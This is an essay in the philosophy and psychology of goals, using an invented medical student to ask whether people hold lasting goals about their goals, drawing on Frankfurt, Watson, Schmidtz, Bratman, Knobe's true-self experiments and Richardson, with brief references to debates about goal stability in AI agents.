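# Whether people hold lasting goals about their goals or mainly pursue activities, promises and outcomes

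## What is a goal about goals, and how does it differ from a bigger goal?

A goal about goals concerns which goals to have, keep, drop or rank. Someone who wants to find a vocation has one, and so does someone who means to take on fewer projects next year. Philosophers discuss such goals in the theory of practical reason, where they help explain how a person could choose what to aim at as well as how to get it. Psychologists have written more about broad goals, such as being healthy, and the narrower goals that serve them. Evidence that people hold broad goals does not by itself show that they hold goals about goals.

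The question also arises for artificial agents. In the 2022 post *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked why writers on AI safety so often assume that a highly capable system would have one unchanging goal directing everything else it does. Humans are capable, nostalgebraist argued, yet their goals change, often with their own approval. If the assumption is wrong, such a system might be open to persuasion as a person is, and nostalgebraist thought it might then be less difficult to align with human aims.

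### One person's pursuits

Marta, an invented medical student, runs most mornings. She has promised to drive her father to hospital on Friday. She wants to pass her pharmacology exam in June, and she wants to be a good doctor. She also wants to settle on a career worth caring about, because after three years of medical school she still isn't sure about medicine.

Passing the exam is an outcome goal because Marta aims at a state she can reach. *A Goal by Any Other Name* (Milyavskaya, Leduc-Cummings and colleagues, 2022) cites a definition of "goal" in roughly this sense, as a desired end state that a person is committed to attaining. It contrasts this with the psychologist Brian Little's "personal projects", which are closer to what people do than to what they want. Marta succeeds if she gets a pass mark, and then the goal is over. If she fails, that also happens on a particular date.

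Running is an activity Marta values doing, and it has no built-in point of completion. She finishes this morning's run when she reaches her front door, but that doesn't complete the activity of running. The philosopher Kieran Setiya, in *The Midlife Crisis* (2014), calls ends of this kind "atelic" and contrasts them with ends that people exhaust by achieving them. His examples in MIT News' *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* include reading, parenting and time with friends. Marta succeeds at running by doing it, though she can also do it badly, neglect it or give it up.

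In *Choosing Ends*, the philosopher David Schmidtz (2008) imagines waking up wanting to run two miles. He might want the run for its own sake, which would make it a final end. He might want to run as a means to health. Or he might want aerobic exercise, in which case the run is more a way of exercising than a means to exercise. Marta could run for one or more of these reasons, and running would still be an activity.

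The drive on Friday is different because somebody else has a say in it. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a paper on the promises AI agents make to users, adopts a six-part definition of a commitment, in which a debtor *x* owes a creditor *y* an action *α* once a condition *φ* holds, within a time window *δ*, unless a release *ρ* frees the debtor. Marta is the debtor and her father the creditor. The action is the drive, the condition is that the appointment goes ahead, and the window is Friday morning. If the hospital cancels, the promise never falls due. If her father says that her brother is taking him, he releases her. But if she oversleeps and he takes a taxi, she has broken her promise even though he gets to hospital. Marta would no longer have the goal of passing the exam if she lost all wish to pass it, but losing all wish to drive on Friday would leave her promise in force.

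Being a good doctor is a higher-level goal, which psychologists also call a superordinate goal. It is a broad goal served by narrower ones, such as passing pharmacology and learning to listen to patients. Marta can succeed at it to varying degrees for decades without ever finishing it. She fails if she practises badly or never gets to practise.

Some goals about goals are aims to acquire a goal. Schmidtz gives the example of Kate, a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do with her life but knows that she wants to do something. Her goal is to settle on a career, and she achieves it by deciding on surgery. Schmidtz calls this kind of end "maieutic", after the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by coming to have other ends. Kate succeeds if she adopts a new goal or settles on one that she held only provisionally, and fails if she drifts. Other goals about goals aim to preserve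 existing goals. *Metagoals Endowing* (2024), on the design of advanced AI, uses "metagoal" for aims that include keeping a system's other goals unchanged. A second-order desire, such as wanting not to want a cigarette, is similar, but its object is a desire and the person may have no plan to do anything about it.

### Higher up, or about goals?

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes the usual goal hierarchy, with abstract goals at the top, more specific subgoals in the middle and actions at the bottom. A goal's place in the hierarchy depends on what it serves and what serves it, but whether it is about goals depends on its content. A simple check is to try describing that content without mentioning any goal. Marta can describe being a good doctor this way, by talking about diagnosis, patience and keeping up with the research. She can't do this for settling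 on a career, because a career, as Schmidtz uses the word, is itself a goal or a set of goals.

Whether a goal is about another goal doesn't depend on how big it is. Suppose Marta has entered a half-marathon in May and wants to decide by Sunday night whether to drop that aim until the exam is over. Her Sunday goal is about a goal, but it is small and will be gone by Monday. It sits below an outcome goal in her hierarchy because it serves the exam.

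| | About goals | About something else |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Settle on a career worth caring about | Be a good doctor |
| Narrow | Decide by Sunday whether to drop the half-marathon | Pass pharmacology in June |

Schmidtz distinguishes a goal about goals from a bigger goal by how each connects to other goals. When he jogs two miles to get some exercise, jogging is his way of pursuing exercise. Kate's teenage goal was to settle on a career, and she achieved it by choosing surgery. Once she is in medical school, she is no longer pursuing that goal, and she may be pursuing surgery for its own sake. If she practises surgery only for prestige and stops caring about prestige, she loses her grounds for being a surgeon. But she no longer has the goal of settling on a career because she has achieved it, so her grounds for surgery remain.

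Schmidtz grants that for some people the wish for a career never goes away, and they pursue a particular one, such as surgery, in its service for the rest of their lives. For others, he distinguishes valuing a thing from pursuing it. His car is always valuable to him, but it becomes something to pursue only if the parking brake fails and it starts rolling down the hill. Similarly, Kate can go on valuing having a career without pursuing one in general, and she resumes the search only if she rejects surgery and longs for something new.

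That reply is a problem for the view that people live by lasting goals about goals, because the clearest example of such a goal turns out to be temporary. Schmidtz suggests a broader candidate, the goal of finding things to live for, but he adds that people kept busy by their existing goals are not always looking for more.

A standing goal is one that a person holds over years and across situations, though it need not be active all that time. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems, gives each intention a condition for staying in force and a condition for ending. It also allows an intention to be dormant, meaning that it does not influence present behaviour but remains one of the agent's standing commitments. Marta's aim of being a good doctor is dormant while she sleeps, whereas Kate's aim of settling on a career ended once she had settled on one. A dormant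 goal and a finished one look much the same from outside for years at a time.

### The redescription problem

A change of wording can blur all these distinctions. If Marta says "my goal is to keep my promises", the drive on Friday sounds like an outcome goal. If she says that she runs with the aim of running, the activity sounds like one too. Some definitions in psychology already blur the distinctions. Hommel (2021), in *GOALIATH*, quotes a well-known one from Austin and Vancouver, who define goals as internal representations of desired states, with states "broadly construed as outcomes, events, or processes". Running is a process, so Marta's wish to run is a goal on this definition, even before anyone asks her about it.

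Moral philosophers have worked out this manoeuvre in detail and call it "consequentializing". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains, one counts an act as part of its own outcome, then ranks any outcome containing a forbidden act lower. This turns a theory about duties into a theory about results that gives the same verdicts. The entry notes that one can just as well "Kantianize" a theory about results. One can also redescribe any goal as a goal about goals. For example, if Marta wants to pass, one can say that she wants her goal of passing to succeed. If that counts, then everybody has goals about goals, and the claim that they do is uninformative.

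Sometimes the difference is only verbal. Some of the philosophers who consequentialize think that two theories with the same verdicts in every possible case are one theory in two notations, like a temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. Abel and Ho (2026) make a similar point about goals in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. On their account, a goal's meaning is how it ranks policies, or ways of acting across situations. Eating out less and cooking at home more are then nearly the same goal, since they rank roughly the same policies above the rest. The wording may still affect planning, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid, but it doesn't change what counts as acting well on the goal.

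By the same criterion, two descriptions differ in substance if they rank ways of acting differently in some situation. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. Marta would face the same choice if her two brothers had each promised their father something and she could get them to keep their word only by breaking her own promise to drive him on Friday. If her goal is that promises get kept, she should break hers, because two kept promises are better than one. If she is bound by her own promise, she should drive him.

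Someone who wants to describe Marta's goal as an outcome can say that she wanted *her* promises to be kept. But that description needs changing again if breaking Friday's promise would let her keep two later ones of her own. Philosophers disagree about whether such changes can always make the description fit. Jamie Dreier thinks they can for every plausible moral theory. Campbell Brown disagrees, citing dilemmas in which every available act is wrong, as might be the case if Marta had carelessly promised to be in two places at once on Friday. An ordinary ranking of outcomes can't represent such a dilemma, because it always leaves at least one option that nothing outranks, and that option is permissible. Some defenders reply that the ranking could be circular, which Brown disputes. Either way, an outcome description that fits every case has to include whose promise it was and when it lapses.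 Calling Marta's goal an outcome then no longer rules anything out, and all the information about her is in the ranking.

We can tell her other aims apart in the same way. If she runs only to be fit, a pill that gave her the same fitness would remove her reason to run. If every hospital in the region cut its training places and her only goal was to be a good doctor, she would apply further away. If she also had the goal of settling on a career worth caring about, she may also ask whether medicine is worth moving for, and a teaching job would become an option, though it would do nothing for her goal of being a good doctor.

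Goals are still hard to infer from behaviour. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse running towards cheese wants this piece, any piece, or relief from hunger, and whether it would still run if it could eat the cheese only later. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, which seems a stronger claim than the question about Marta requires. There will always be finer versions of a goal than the evidence can separate, but Marta's behaviour on an ordinary Friday can show whether her goal concerns "my promise" or "promises in general".

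Hommel's worry is harder to dismiss. He argues that observers describe behaviour in terms of goals because it is efficient, and forget that the goal may be mainly in their own heads. Whether anything in the agent corresponds to that goal is an empirical question. A biographer might conclude that Marta spent her life searching for a vocation when she had made six decisions for six unrelated reasons.

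### Four tests

Evidence about real people can be held against four questions, each of which Marta's pursuits can pass or fail separately.

1. Is the content about goals? Settling on a career passes, and so does Sunday's decision about the half-marathon. Being a good doctor fails, however important it is to her.
2. Does it last? Sunday's decision fails. Being a good doctor may well pass. Settling on a career lasts until she settles, and a researcher who finds it again ten years later would need to know whether it had been there all along or whether she had formed it afresh.
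3. Does it select or exclude lower goals? If Marta takes up whatever her friends are taking up, her wish for a career worth caring about is idle, even if she would sincerely report it in a questionnaire. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* has a name for the general condition, "inert intent": commitments that exist but rarely influence behaviour.
4. Does she act to revise or protect goals in its light? She might spend a week in a village practice to find out whether she could come to care about that kind of medicine. She might turn down a well-paid summer job at a bank because she suspects that she would start wanting the money.

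The third test is the easiest to read too much into. Being a good doctor also rules out some goals, such as a weekend job that would leave Marta too tired for the wards, so evidence that a higher-level goal is selecting lower ones could come from a goal that isn't about goals. The fourth test has a similar problem. *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover*, a post on AI agents, gives hunger strikers as an example of people who reasoned about their top-level goals and changed them. Perhaps they did, but a striker who has always cared more about a cause than about staying alive could starve without revising any goal, and the fast would look the same. To distinguish the two cases, we would need to know whether the striker's ranking of goals changed and whether the striker set out to change it.

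A person who passes only the first and fourth tests occasionally sorts out what to aim at, for example after a failed exam or a divorce. This falls well short of running one's life by lasting goals about goals, which would require passing all four tests.

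## Does self-government require desires or policies about one's own desires?

Several philosophers have argued that nobody governs herself without an attitude roughly like wanting to want something, which is about the simplest attitude a person can take towards her own goals. Self-government here means more than getting what one wants, since an addict who takes a drug gets something he wants but may feel that the craving controls his life. If these philosophers are right, anyone who runs her own life has at least a rudimentary goal about her goals. Their arguments could support the claim that people can form attitudes towards their own desires, or the claim that these attitudes usually determine what people do. The first claim is much easier to defend.

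### Frankfurt's three addicts

Harry Frankfurt made the best-known case that self-government requires desires about one's own desires in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971; reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will*, 1982). He starts with first-order desires, which are desires to do or not do something. Marta, the medical student, wants to sleep late on Friday and also wants to drive her father to hospital. Many such desires never lead to action, so Frankfurt reserves the word "will" for the desire that moves a person to act. If Marta stays in bed, her will was to sleep, even if she had fully intended to get up.

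A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and thinks he would help them more if he knew what it is like to crave the drug. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it and may arrange things so that he can't. A second-order volition is stronger, in Frankfurt's account, because the person wants a particular desire to be his will. For example, someone may want his desire to work to prevail over his other desires. He must already want to work to some extent, but that desire may not prevail.

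Frankfurt considers second-order volitions essential to being a person. He calls a creature with desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton". Animals and very young children are wantons, and some adults may be. A wanton can be clever and deliberate carefully about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

Frankfurt compares three addicts who have the same irresistible physical craving. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and always fights it without success. He wants to act on his desire to abstain, so when he takes the drug, it makes sense for him to say he took it against his will. The wanton addict may also have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew the craving if it began to fade. His will isn't free, because he would take the drug whatever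 he thought of the craving. But Frankfurt holds that he takes it freely and may be responsible for doing so, because the desire he acts on is also the one he wants to act on.

A second-order volition doesn't determine what the addict does in any of these cases. The unwilling addict's volition never stops him from taking the drug, the willing addict would take it even without his volition, and the wanton has no such volition. The willing addict comes closest to having a standing goal about goals, since he would act to maintain his craving, but his attitude would make a difference only if the craving weakened. The examples support the claim that people can form attitudes towards their desires, but not that such attitudes usually govern people.

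Frankfurt's view allows that people may spend little time supervising themselves. He accepts that adults act wantonly more or less often, and that some people are kind when they want to be, without forethought or effort. On his account, a person can also form a second-order volition for any reason, even capriciously. Marta could form one at breakfast and lose it by lunch, and it would then not count as lasting.

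### What gives the higher desire its authority?

The unwilling addict wants the drug, wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to win. Frankfurt thinks this last desire, a second-order volition, puts the addict himself on the side of abstaining. In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson asked why it should, since it is one more desire and only increases "the number of contenders". The addict might not care whether he acts on it, and so be a wanton about his second-order desires. A third-order desire in its favour would raise the same question, and so on without end.

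Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971 and replied that a person can stop it by identifying himself decisively with one of his desires. If someone wants without reservation to act on his desire to concentrate on his work, that commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and he can properly insist that the question of whether he wants to want this doesn't arise.

Watson thought this either lame or a change of subject. If "decisive" just means that the person refuses to consider desires of a still higher order, the stopping point is arbitrary. If the commitment has some authority of its own, then self-government depends on the commitment rather than on the orders of desire. The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, adds that nobody can settle whether questions remain about something just by deciding. A person may become too tired to keep evaluating herself,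 but that gives no authority to the desire she had reached.

Frankfurt returned to the problem several times. Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires and Beliefs*, cite his 1987 essay *Identification and Wholeheartedness* as a further development of his idea of identification. There he compares making a decisive commitment to checking a sum. Someone could keep checking forever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once she is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Likewise, a person's commitment is decisive if she makes it believing that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind.

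This answers part of Piper's complaint, because the person now has a reason to stop. But a sum has a right answer whether or not anyone checks it. If nothing other than Marta's own desires could make it right or wrong for her to want to be a doctor, it is hard to say what she would be checking.

The same essay makes wholeheartedness central. A wholehearted person may still have conflicting desires, but she isn't divided about which ones she sides with. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), Frankfurt explained this as satisfaction with one's desires, meaning that one has no tendency to try to change them. This satisfaction isn't another desire, so it needs no further desire to back it up, and the regress stops. But a person can lack any tendency to change because she is depressed or worn out, and it seems wrong to say that she then governs herself especially well.

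Frankfurt's work on caring is more relevant to lasting goals. The reference article *Harry Frankfurt* describes his view that a thing becomes important to a person when she starts caring about it, even if it was unimportant to her before. Frankfurt also thinks that caring, unlike wanting an ice cream, can't last only half a minute, because it involves guiding one's conduct by the thing over a period. A person who cares is also not indifferent to losing the desire. If Marta wants to be a doctor but would be content to wake up with no interest in medicine, she doesn't care about being a doctor in Frankfurt's sense.

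Caring therefore includes a lasting attitude towards one's own desires. But a person usually cares about something other than her own desires, such as her father, her patients or running. Marta's wish to go on caring about her father may stay in the background all her life, because nothing threatens it.

Another difficulty is where the higher attitudes come from. In his introduction to the anthology, Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, whose rulers condition them to like their lives, might have perfectly effective second-order volitions. They would act on the desires they want to act on, but their rulers would have chosen both those desires and the wish to act on them. He concedes that the point also applies to his own theory.

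### Watson's alternative: deciding what to do

Watson's theory replaces the orders of desire with a distinction between desiring and valuing. In *Free Agency*, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. He sees nothing in favour of doing so, not even a slight value that other considerations outweigh. Watson calls the considerations behind a person's all-things-considered judgments her valuational system, and the considerations that move her to act her motivational system. She is free to the extent that she can act on her values. Her freedom depends on whether her motives come from her judgment of what is worth doing, and both kinds of motive can be first-order.

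This gives Watson a different way to stop the regress. Marta can reject one of her values, but only by judging it against others she still holds. She can't coherently step back from all of them at once, because she would have nothing left to judge by. Watson doesn't claim that the remaining values will be consistent or complete.

Watson then objects to Frankfurt's picture of how people deliberate. Frankfurt seems to imagine someone who surveys the desires she already has and chooses one to act on. Watson thinks that people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, and that they often settle on something they hadn't wanted until they thought about it. When Marta wonders whether to offer her father the lift, she thinks about his appointment and the bus timetable, not about which of her desires she would like to act on.

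Once she has decided to drive, she will presumably also want her desire to drive to defeat her desire to sleep, so she has a second-order volition. But on Watson's account, her reasons for driving produced that volition, and it played no part in her choice. If every considered decision produces a second-order volition as a by-product, and each counts as a goal about goals, almost everyone has thousands of such goals, and they are no more informative than the goal of having one's goals succeed.

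Sometimes, however, the practical question is about a desire. If Marta turns down the bank job, she can't explain why without mentioning what she might come to want. Similarly, the unwilling addict may look for a treatment to remove his craving. Watson leaves room for such cases by saying only that commitments are "generally" to courses of action. That is a claim about how often people deliberate each way, and neither he nor Frankfurt gives any figures.

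### Do people find the true self in second-order desires?

Frankfurt's argument is appealing largely because the unwilling addict's craving doesn't seem to be really his own. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, the experimental philosopher Joshua Knobe (2024) argues that this intuition doesn't come from the addict's second-order desires. He describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Most people think her true self wants to quit. In a reversed case, Sandra has a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she could lose it, because her friends all use the drug. If second-order desires determined the true self, the aversion should seem foreign to her. Knobe maintains that people still tend to see it as hers, because they assume that a person's true self draws her towards what is good.

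Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, gave 54 undergraduates one of two stories about a man called Jim. In one, Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination, acts on it and wishes he could stop feeling it. In the other, he believes in favouring his own race but sometimes feels a pull towards equality and wishes he could stop feeling it. Students rated whether Jim "actually values" what he was pulled towards, from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement). The average was 4.41 for equality and 6.63 for discrimination. When they rated whether his true self drew him that way, the averages were 4.07 and 5.63.

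Jim rejects the pull in both stories, so his second-order desire can't explain the difference. But 4.41 is close to the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that the students only leaned towards saying the reluctant egalitarian valued equality.

Another experiment by Newman and colleagues measured second-order desires directly. They asked 327 adults online about people who did something good or bad, either deliberately or on an overwhelming impulse. For instance, one man gives a homeless person his only jacket, and another smashes the window of a car parked too close to his. Participants rated on nine-point scales how much the act reflected the person's true self and how much he had wanted to have the impulse.

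| Act | Reflected his true self | Wanted to have the impulse |
|---|---|---|
| Bad, impulsive | 6.11 | 4.81 |
| Bad, deliberate | 7.11 | 6.18 |
| Good, impulsive | 7.14 | 5.53 |
| Good, deliberate | 7.18 | 6.76 |

Participants rated people who acted on impulse more than a point lower on wanting to have the impulse, whether the act was good or bad. Yet they thought an impulsive act was less true to the person only when it was bad. The true-self ratings also helped explain statistically how much praise and blame participants gave, but the ratings of second-order desire did not. The pattern of praise and blame was weak in this sample and fell just short of statistical significance (p = .08).

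The researchers also tried changing beliefs about the true self. They told 570 people either that a man called John was good at heart or that he was evil at heart, then gave them one of the earlier stories about him. The description shifted judgments of his happiness by about half a standard deviation, but shifted judgments of what he valued by only a tenth of a standard deviation. So the evidence that beliefs about the true self cause people to credit someone with a value is weak.

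The moral slant has replicated well. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) used a sample of 803 Americans to repeat two studies from a related paper by Newman, Bloom and Knobe. Participants again saw changes for the better as more reflective of the true self than changes for the worse. Political views also mattered, and their effect was much larger than in the original. In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes*, De Freitas and colleagues extended the work to people with a low opinion of humanity and to three cultures outside the United States.

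Lee and Feldman did not repeat the original paper's most relevant study for Frankfurt's view. In that study, participants read about a man whose considered view of homosexuality conflicted with his feelings. Liberals tended to see the considered view as part of his true self when it was accepting, while conservatives tended to do so when it was disapproving.

To isolate the role of second-order desires, one needs a case in which neither option is morally better. Knobe suggests a student who feels drawn to major A, concludes on reflection that she should study B, and wants to stop wanting A. He reports, without giving figures, that most people see the urge towards A as closer to her true self, which is the opposite of what Frankfurt's view would predict.

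The nearest evidence comes from *The Head, Heart, and Soul*, which reports four experiments with 3,399 American adults. In one, 1,199 people judged what someone "authentically preferred" when gut and head disagreed about ordinary matters, such as having a coffee, or bad acts, such as stealing a sandwich. According to the paper's supplemental materials, the moral difference was 0.91 standard deviations, while the advantage of gut over head was only 0.18. In the neutral cases, an estimated 54.5% traced the authentic preference to the gut and 42.5% to the head, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone can follow her head without wanting to be rid of her gut feeling, so the study doesn't test second-order desires directly. It gives Knobe's claim about neutral cases slight support at best.

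All these participants judged whether a desire was a person's own, mostly after reading a few lines about a stranger. Their answers weaken the unwilling addict as evidence for Frankfurt's view, because readers' intuition about the case may come from their dislike of heroin. The answers don't show whether second-order volitions help a person govern herself.

### From desires to policies

Michael Bratman, another American philosopher, starts with how people plan. On Monday Marta decides to drive her father on Friday. Her plan is partial, since she hasn't thought about the route or the parking, but it means she has to find a car by Thursday night. It also rules out some options. When a friend offers her a Friday morning shift, she needn't weigh it against the drive, because it conflicts with what she already intends. And she doesn't reconsider the plan each evening unless something relevant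 changes.

A person can want to drive and want to sleep late without being irrational, but planning to do both when she can't is a mistake. In *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Bratman describes norms of consistency, coherence and stability for plans, and argues that following them benefits people with limited time and knowledge. He doesn't think these benefits fully explain why the norms bind a planner in a particular case, and he looks to self-government for the rest of the explanation.

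A policy is an intention with general content, such as to run on weekday mornings. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), Bratman argues that any reasonably complete theory of human action must mention that people reflect on their motives, plan ahead and see themselves as acting over time. Self-governing policies combine these features. They are standing intentions about which desires to treat as reasons in deliberation, and how much weight to give them. Suppose Marta notices that she is drawn to surgery partly because her most competitive classmates are. She might adopt a policy of giving prestige no weight when she chooses a specialty. She can follow this policy without trying to stop wanting prestige.

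Bratman must still explain why such a policy represents Marta's own position better than a second-order desire does. Muckle (2023) outlines his answer in *Self-Governing Policies*. It draws on John Locke's approach to personal identity, on which psychological connections make someone the same person over time. Marta's policy is one of those connections. She adopts it in March, and in October she remembers it and reasons accordingly. It has authority because it helps connect her thinking across those months, so no third-order desire needs to approve it. Bratman adds that it must not conflict with her other self-governing policies.

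Holding together may not be enough for self-government. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, argues that someone can act on stable intentions without the action being properly attributable to him, and gives the example of "an unwilling but planning addict". Such a man might keep appointments with his dealer more faithfully than Marta keeps hers with the library. Bratman can reply that a plan to get a drug isn't a policy about what to treat as a reason. But suppose the addict gives up the struggle and adopts a policy of treating the craving as decisive whenever it comes. His life would then be well organised, but he might still hate it, and it isn't obvious that he would be governing it.

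Even so, a policy is a much better candidate for a lasting goal about goals than a second-order desire is. Marta's policy is about how much weight to give her own desires, so it has the right content, at least if goals include what she wants as well as what she has resolved to get. It is general and resists reconsideration, so we can expect her to keep it longer than a passing wish. It also affects which specialties she rules out when she deliberates. Of these features, a second-order desire guarantees only the right content. Whether the policy would lead her to revise a goal depends on what other reasons she finds for choosing surgery once she has set prestige aside.

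Most policies, though, such as running on weekday mornings or never lending money to relatives, are not about desires. Evidence that people live by policies would therefore not show that they live by self-governing ones.

Whether ordinary people need a self-governing policy depends on what goes wrong without one. Marta can keep her promise, pass her exam and go on running with only plans and some idea of what is worth doing. Watson calls it "something of a fiction" that most people have coherent life-plans, although he thinks everyone has some long-term aims and principles they would defend. Those can govern much of what people do without being about desires. But Watson also describes desires that distort a person's judgment only while she has them, so that in a cool moment she regrets their influence and thinks she should guard against them. If the desire for prestige affects Marta this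 way, deciding afresh each time won't help, because she will be judging under its influence. A policy she adopted beforehand might help, and she could need one only for prestige.

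## Can people choose their final ends?

Marta's policy of ignoring prestige rules out one reason for picking a specialty, but she still has to pick one, and she would like it to be work she wants to do for its own sake. It is hard to see how she could reason her way to that choice. On the usual view of practical reasoning, a person starts with something she wants and works out how to get it. Marta studies pharmacology to pass the exam, and she wants to pass the exam to become a doctor. Eventually she reaches something she wants for no further reason, which is a final end. But if all her reasoning starts from final ends, she seems unable to use it to choose one. Bertrand Russell accepted this conclusion. In a passage that Schmidtz quotes, he wrote that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends".

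A goal about goals might solve the puzzle. If Marta already has an aim that she can achieve only by acquiring a final end, she can ask which final end would achieve it.

### Choosing an end and pursuing it

The maieutic ends that Schmidtz describes, such as the teenage Kate's goal of settling on a career, are aims of this sort. He argues that even if Kate chose surgery in order to have a career, surgery need not be only a means for her, because people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another. He may have nurtured his love of writing partly because it helped him get a university job, but he doubts that he would lose all desire to write when he retired. He says that whether people usually keep their original reasons is an empirical question. Someone who takes up a goal in order to play a game makes a similar switch, although she drops the goal when the game is over.

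This only moves the puzzle back a step, because Kate's wish for a career also needs a reason. Schmidtz treats it as one way of finding something to live for, which strengthens her will to survive and so helps her survive. Survival was at first just an instinct, but she now needs it to pursue surgery and everything else she cares about. The reasons form a circle, which he considers harmless because each link is a factual claim that one thing helps with another.

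Those claims could be false of a particular person, and Schmidtz admits it is hard to say whether everyone's ends develop this way. He means to show only that somebody could start with an instinct and finish with ends that she had reason to choose. The justification is also fairly weak, because the same circle could justify a lifelong vendetta if it kept the person going. He would say only that choosing such an end is rational, and he leaves open whether anything makes an end rational in itself.

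Schmidtz suggests ways to compare ends. Kate plays jazz guitar for its own sake, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it will never give her the sense of competence that surgery does. Bob thinks being high on drugs is good in itself, but he can still reject it as a pursuit because it would leave him less able to pursue other things and less inclined to care about them. Schmidtz thinks that if no option stands out, Kate should eventually pick one and hope to grow into it.

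Simply picking an end runs into the problem of bootstrapping, which *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) raises. If commitment to an end gave a person reason to take the means, she could create reasons by an act of will. Marta could give herself a reason to practise the bassoon for ten years just by resolving to become a bassoonist. Kate's case is better because she had a reason to choose some career before she chose surgery, but that reason would have supported an equally good alternative just as well. Her extra reasons to stick with surgery probably come later, as she gets used to the work and patients come to depend on her. If so, they come from pursuing the end, and choosing it only put her in a position to acquire them.

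### The search for a career and the search for something to live for

Kate's teenage goal is more clearly a goal about goals than a second-order desire or a self-governing policy is. But it lapses once she has settled, and it need not return if she loses what she found. Schmidtz imagines that Kate's husband dies in a car accident. If she had been devoted to him only as a way of having someone to live for, she could go back to looking for a husband. Instead she finds that nobody else will do. She may eventually want to marry again, but that takes time.

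The broader goal of finding things to live for is a serious candidate for a standing goal about goals, because a person can always have more or less to live for and so the goal could last much longer. Yet Schmidtz says that it pushes Kate to make choices without guiding them as her decision to be a surgeon does. It would count against Bob's drug habit, and against a pastime so easy that she soon finished with it, but it leaves most careers open. Although this goal could last a lifetime, it directs rather little of what Kate does, while her search for a career may direct a great deal of it for a few years.

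### Why it matters to have final ends

People usually suppose that activities get their value from the ends they serve. Frankfurt argued in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992), and again in *Some Mysteries of Love* (2000), that ends also get value from the activities that serve them. On his account, people care about achieving their final ends, but they also care about having some, because otherwise they would have nothing worthwhile to do. Doing something useful is important to people for its own sake, and an activity is useful only if it serves something they want for its own sake. Final ends are therefore also a means to having useful things to do.

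This gives a person reason to consider what she would do in pursuing an end as well as what it would achieve. Frankfurt, in a passage Schmidtz quotes, imagines someone who can do a great deal of good by pressing a button. He thinks a life devoted to pressing it would be less meaningful than one devoted to a lesser good that required complex and varied activity. By the same reasoning, Marta should compare specialties partly by what she would do on an ordinary working day in each.

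Frankfurt thinks a person without final ends would be terribly bored. Her attention would dull and she would stop noticing distinctions. In the extreme case, she would have no conscious experience at all. He therefore treats the urge to avoid boredom as a form of self-preservation.

Frankfurt argues that devotion isn't self-serving just because it gives a person's life meaning. He gives the example of a man who tells a woman that loving her gives his life meaning. She wouldn't conclude that he is using her, because he gets this benefit only if he cares about her for her own sake. Schmidtz says much the same about Kate's devotion to her husband and her work. They disagree about how much of this devotion a person can choose. Frankfurt holds that people's final ends come from what they love, which they can't directly control, although they can sometimes bring about conditions that would end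 a love. In the 1992 essay he also argued that a person can't ask what her final ends should be unless she already cares about something. Schmidtz accepts that she needs this starting point, but thinks she may later leave it behind, as people outgrow childhood.

In *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, Moran (2007) argues that Frankfurt uses "final end" in two senses. In the weaker sense, it means anything a person pursues for its own sake, such as tennis. Almost everyone has ends like that. A man may work only to pay the rent, and pay the rent only to have somewhere to live, but it is hard to describe a whole life in which he wants nothing for its own sake. In the stronger sense, a final end is an overarching goal that organises a person's life. People can play tennis half-heartedly or lose interest in it, so showing that they need final ends in the weaker sense doesn't show that they need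 an overarching one. Moran adds that we can admire a life without finding such a purpose in it.

Moran also notes that being a parent or a musician can't be completed, and that this needn't make it seem empty. If people need something worthwhile to do, running and looking after her father could each give Marta some of that, and neither requires a goal about which goals to have.

### Making a vague end specific

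The philosopher David Wiggins argued in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975) that much deliberation starts with a vague goal. Someone wants a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday, and the difficulty is to decide what would count as one. Aurel Kolnai had already argued, in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962), that people who hesitate over means are often weighing ends, because the means affect other things they care about.

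Richardson (1994) gave the most detailed account of this process in *Specifying ends*. He presents specification as an alternative both to deducing an action from a rule and to finding means to an end. Roughly, one end specifies another if anything that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, and the first adds relevant detail, such as where, how or for whom. For example, being a good doctor in a rural practice specifies being a good doctor.

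Marta could specify her end in many ways, so she needs a way to choose among them. *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, which sets out Richardson's approach, proposes that a person should choose the version that best fits all her other ends. If Marta wants to live near her father and to know her patients for years, general practice may fit better than surgery. She needs no further goal about which goals to have, because she can use her existing ends to choose.

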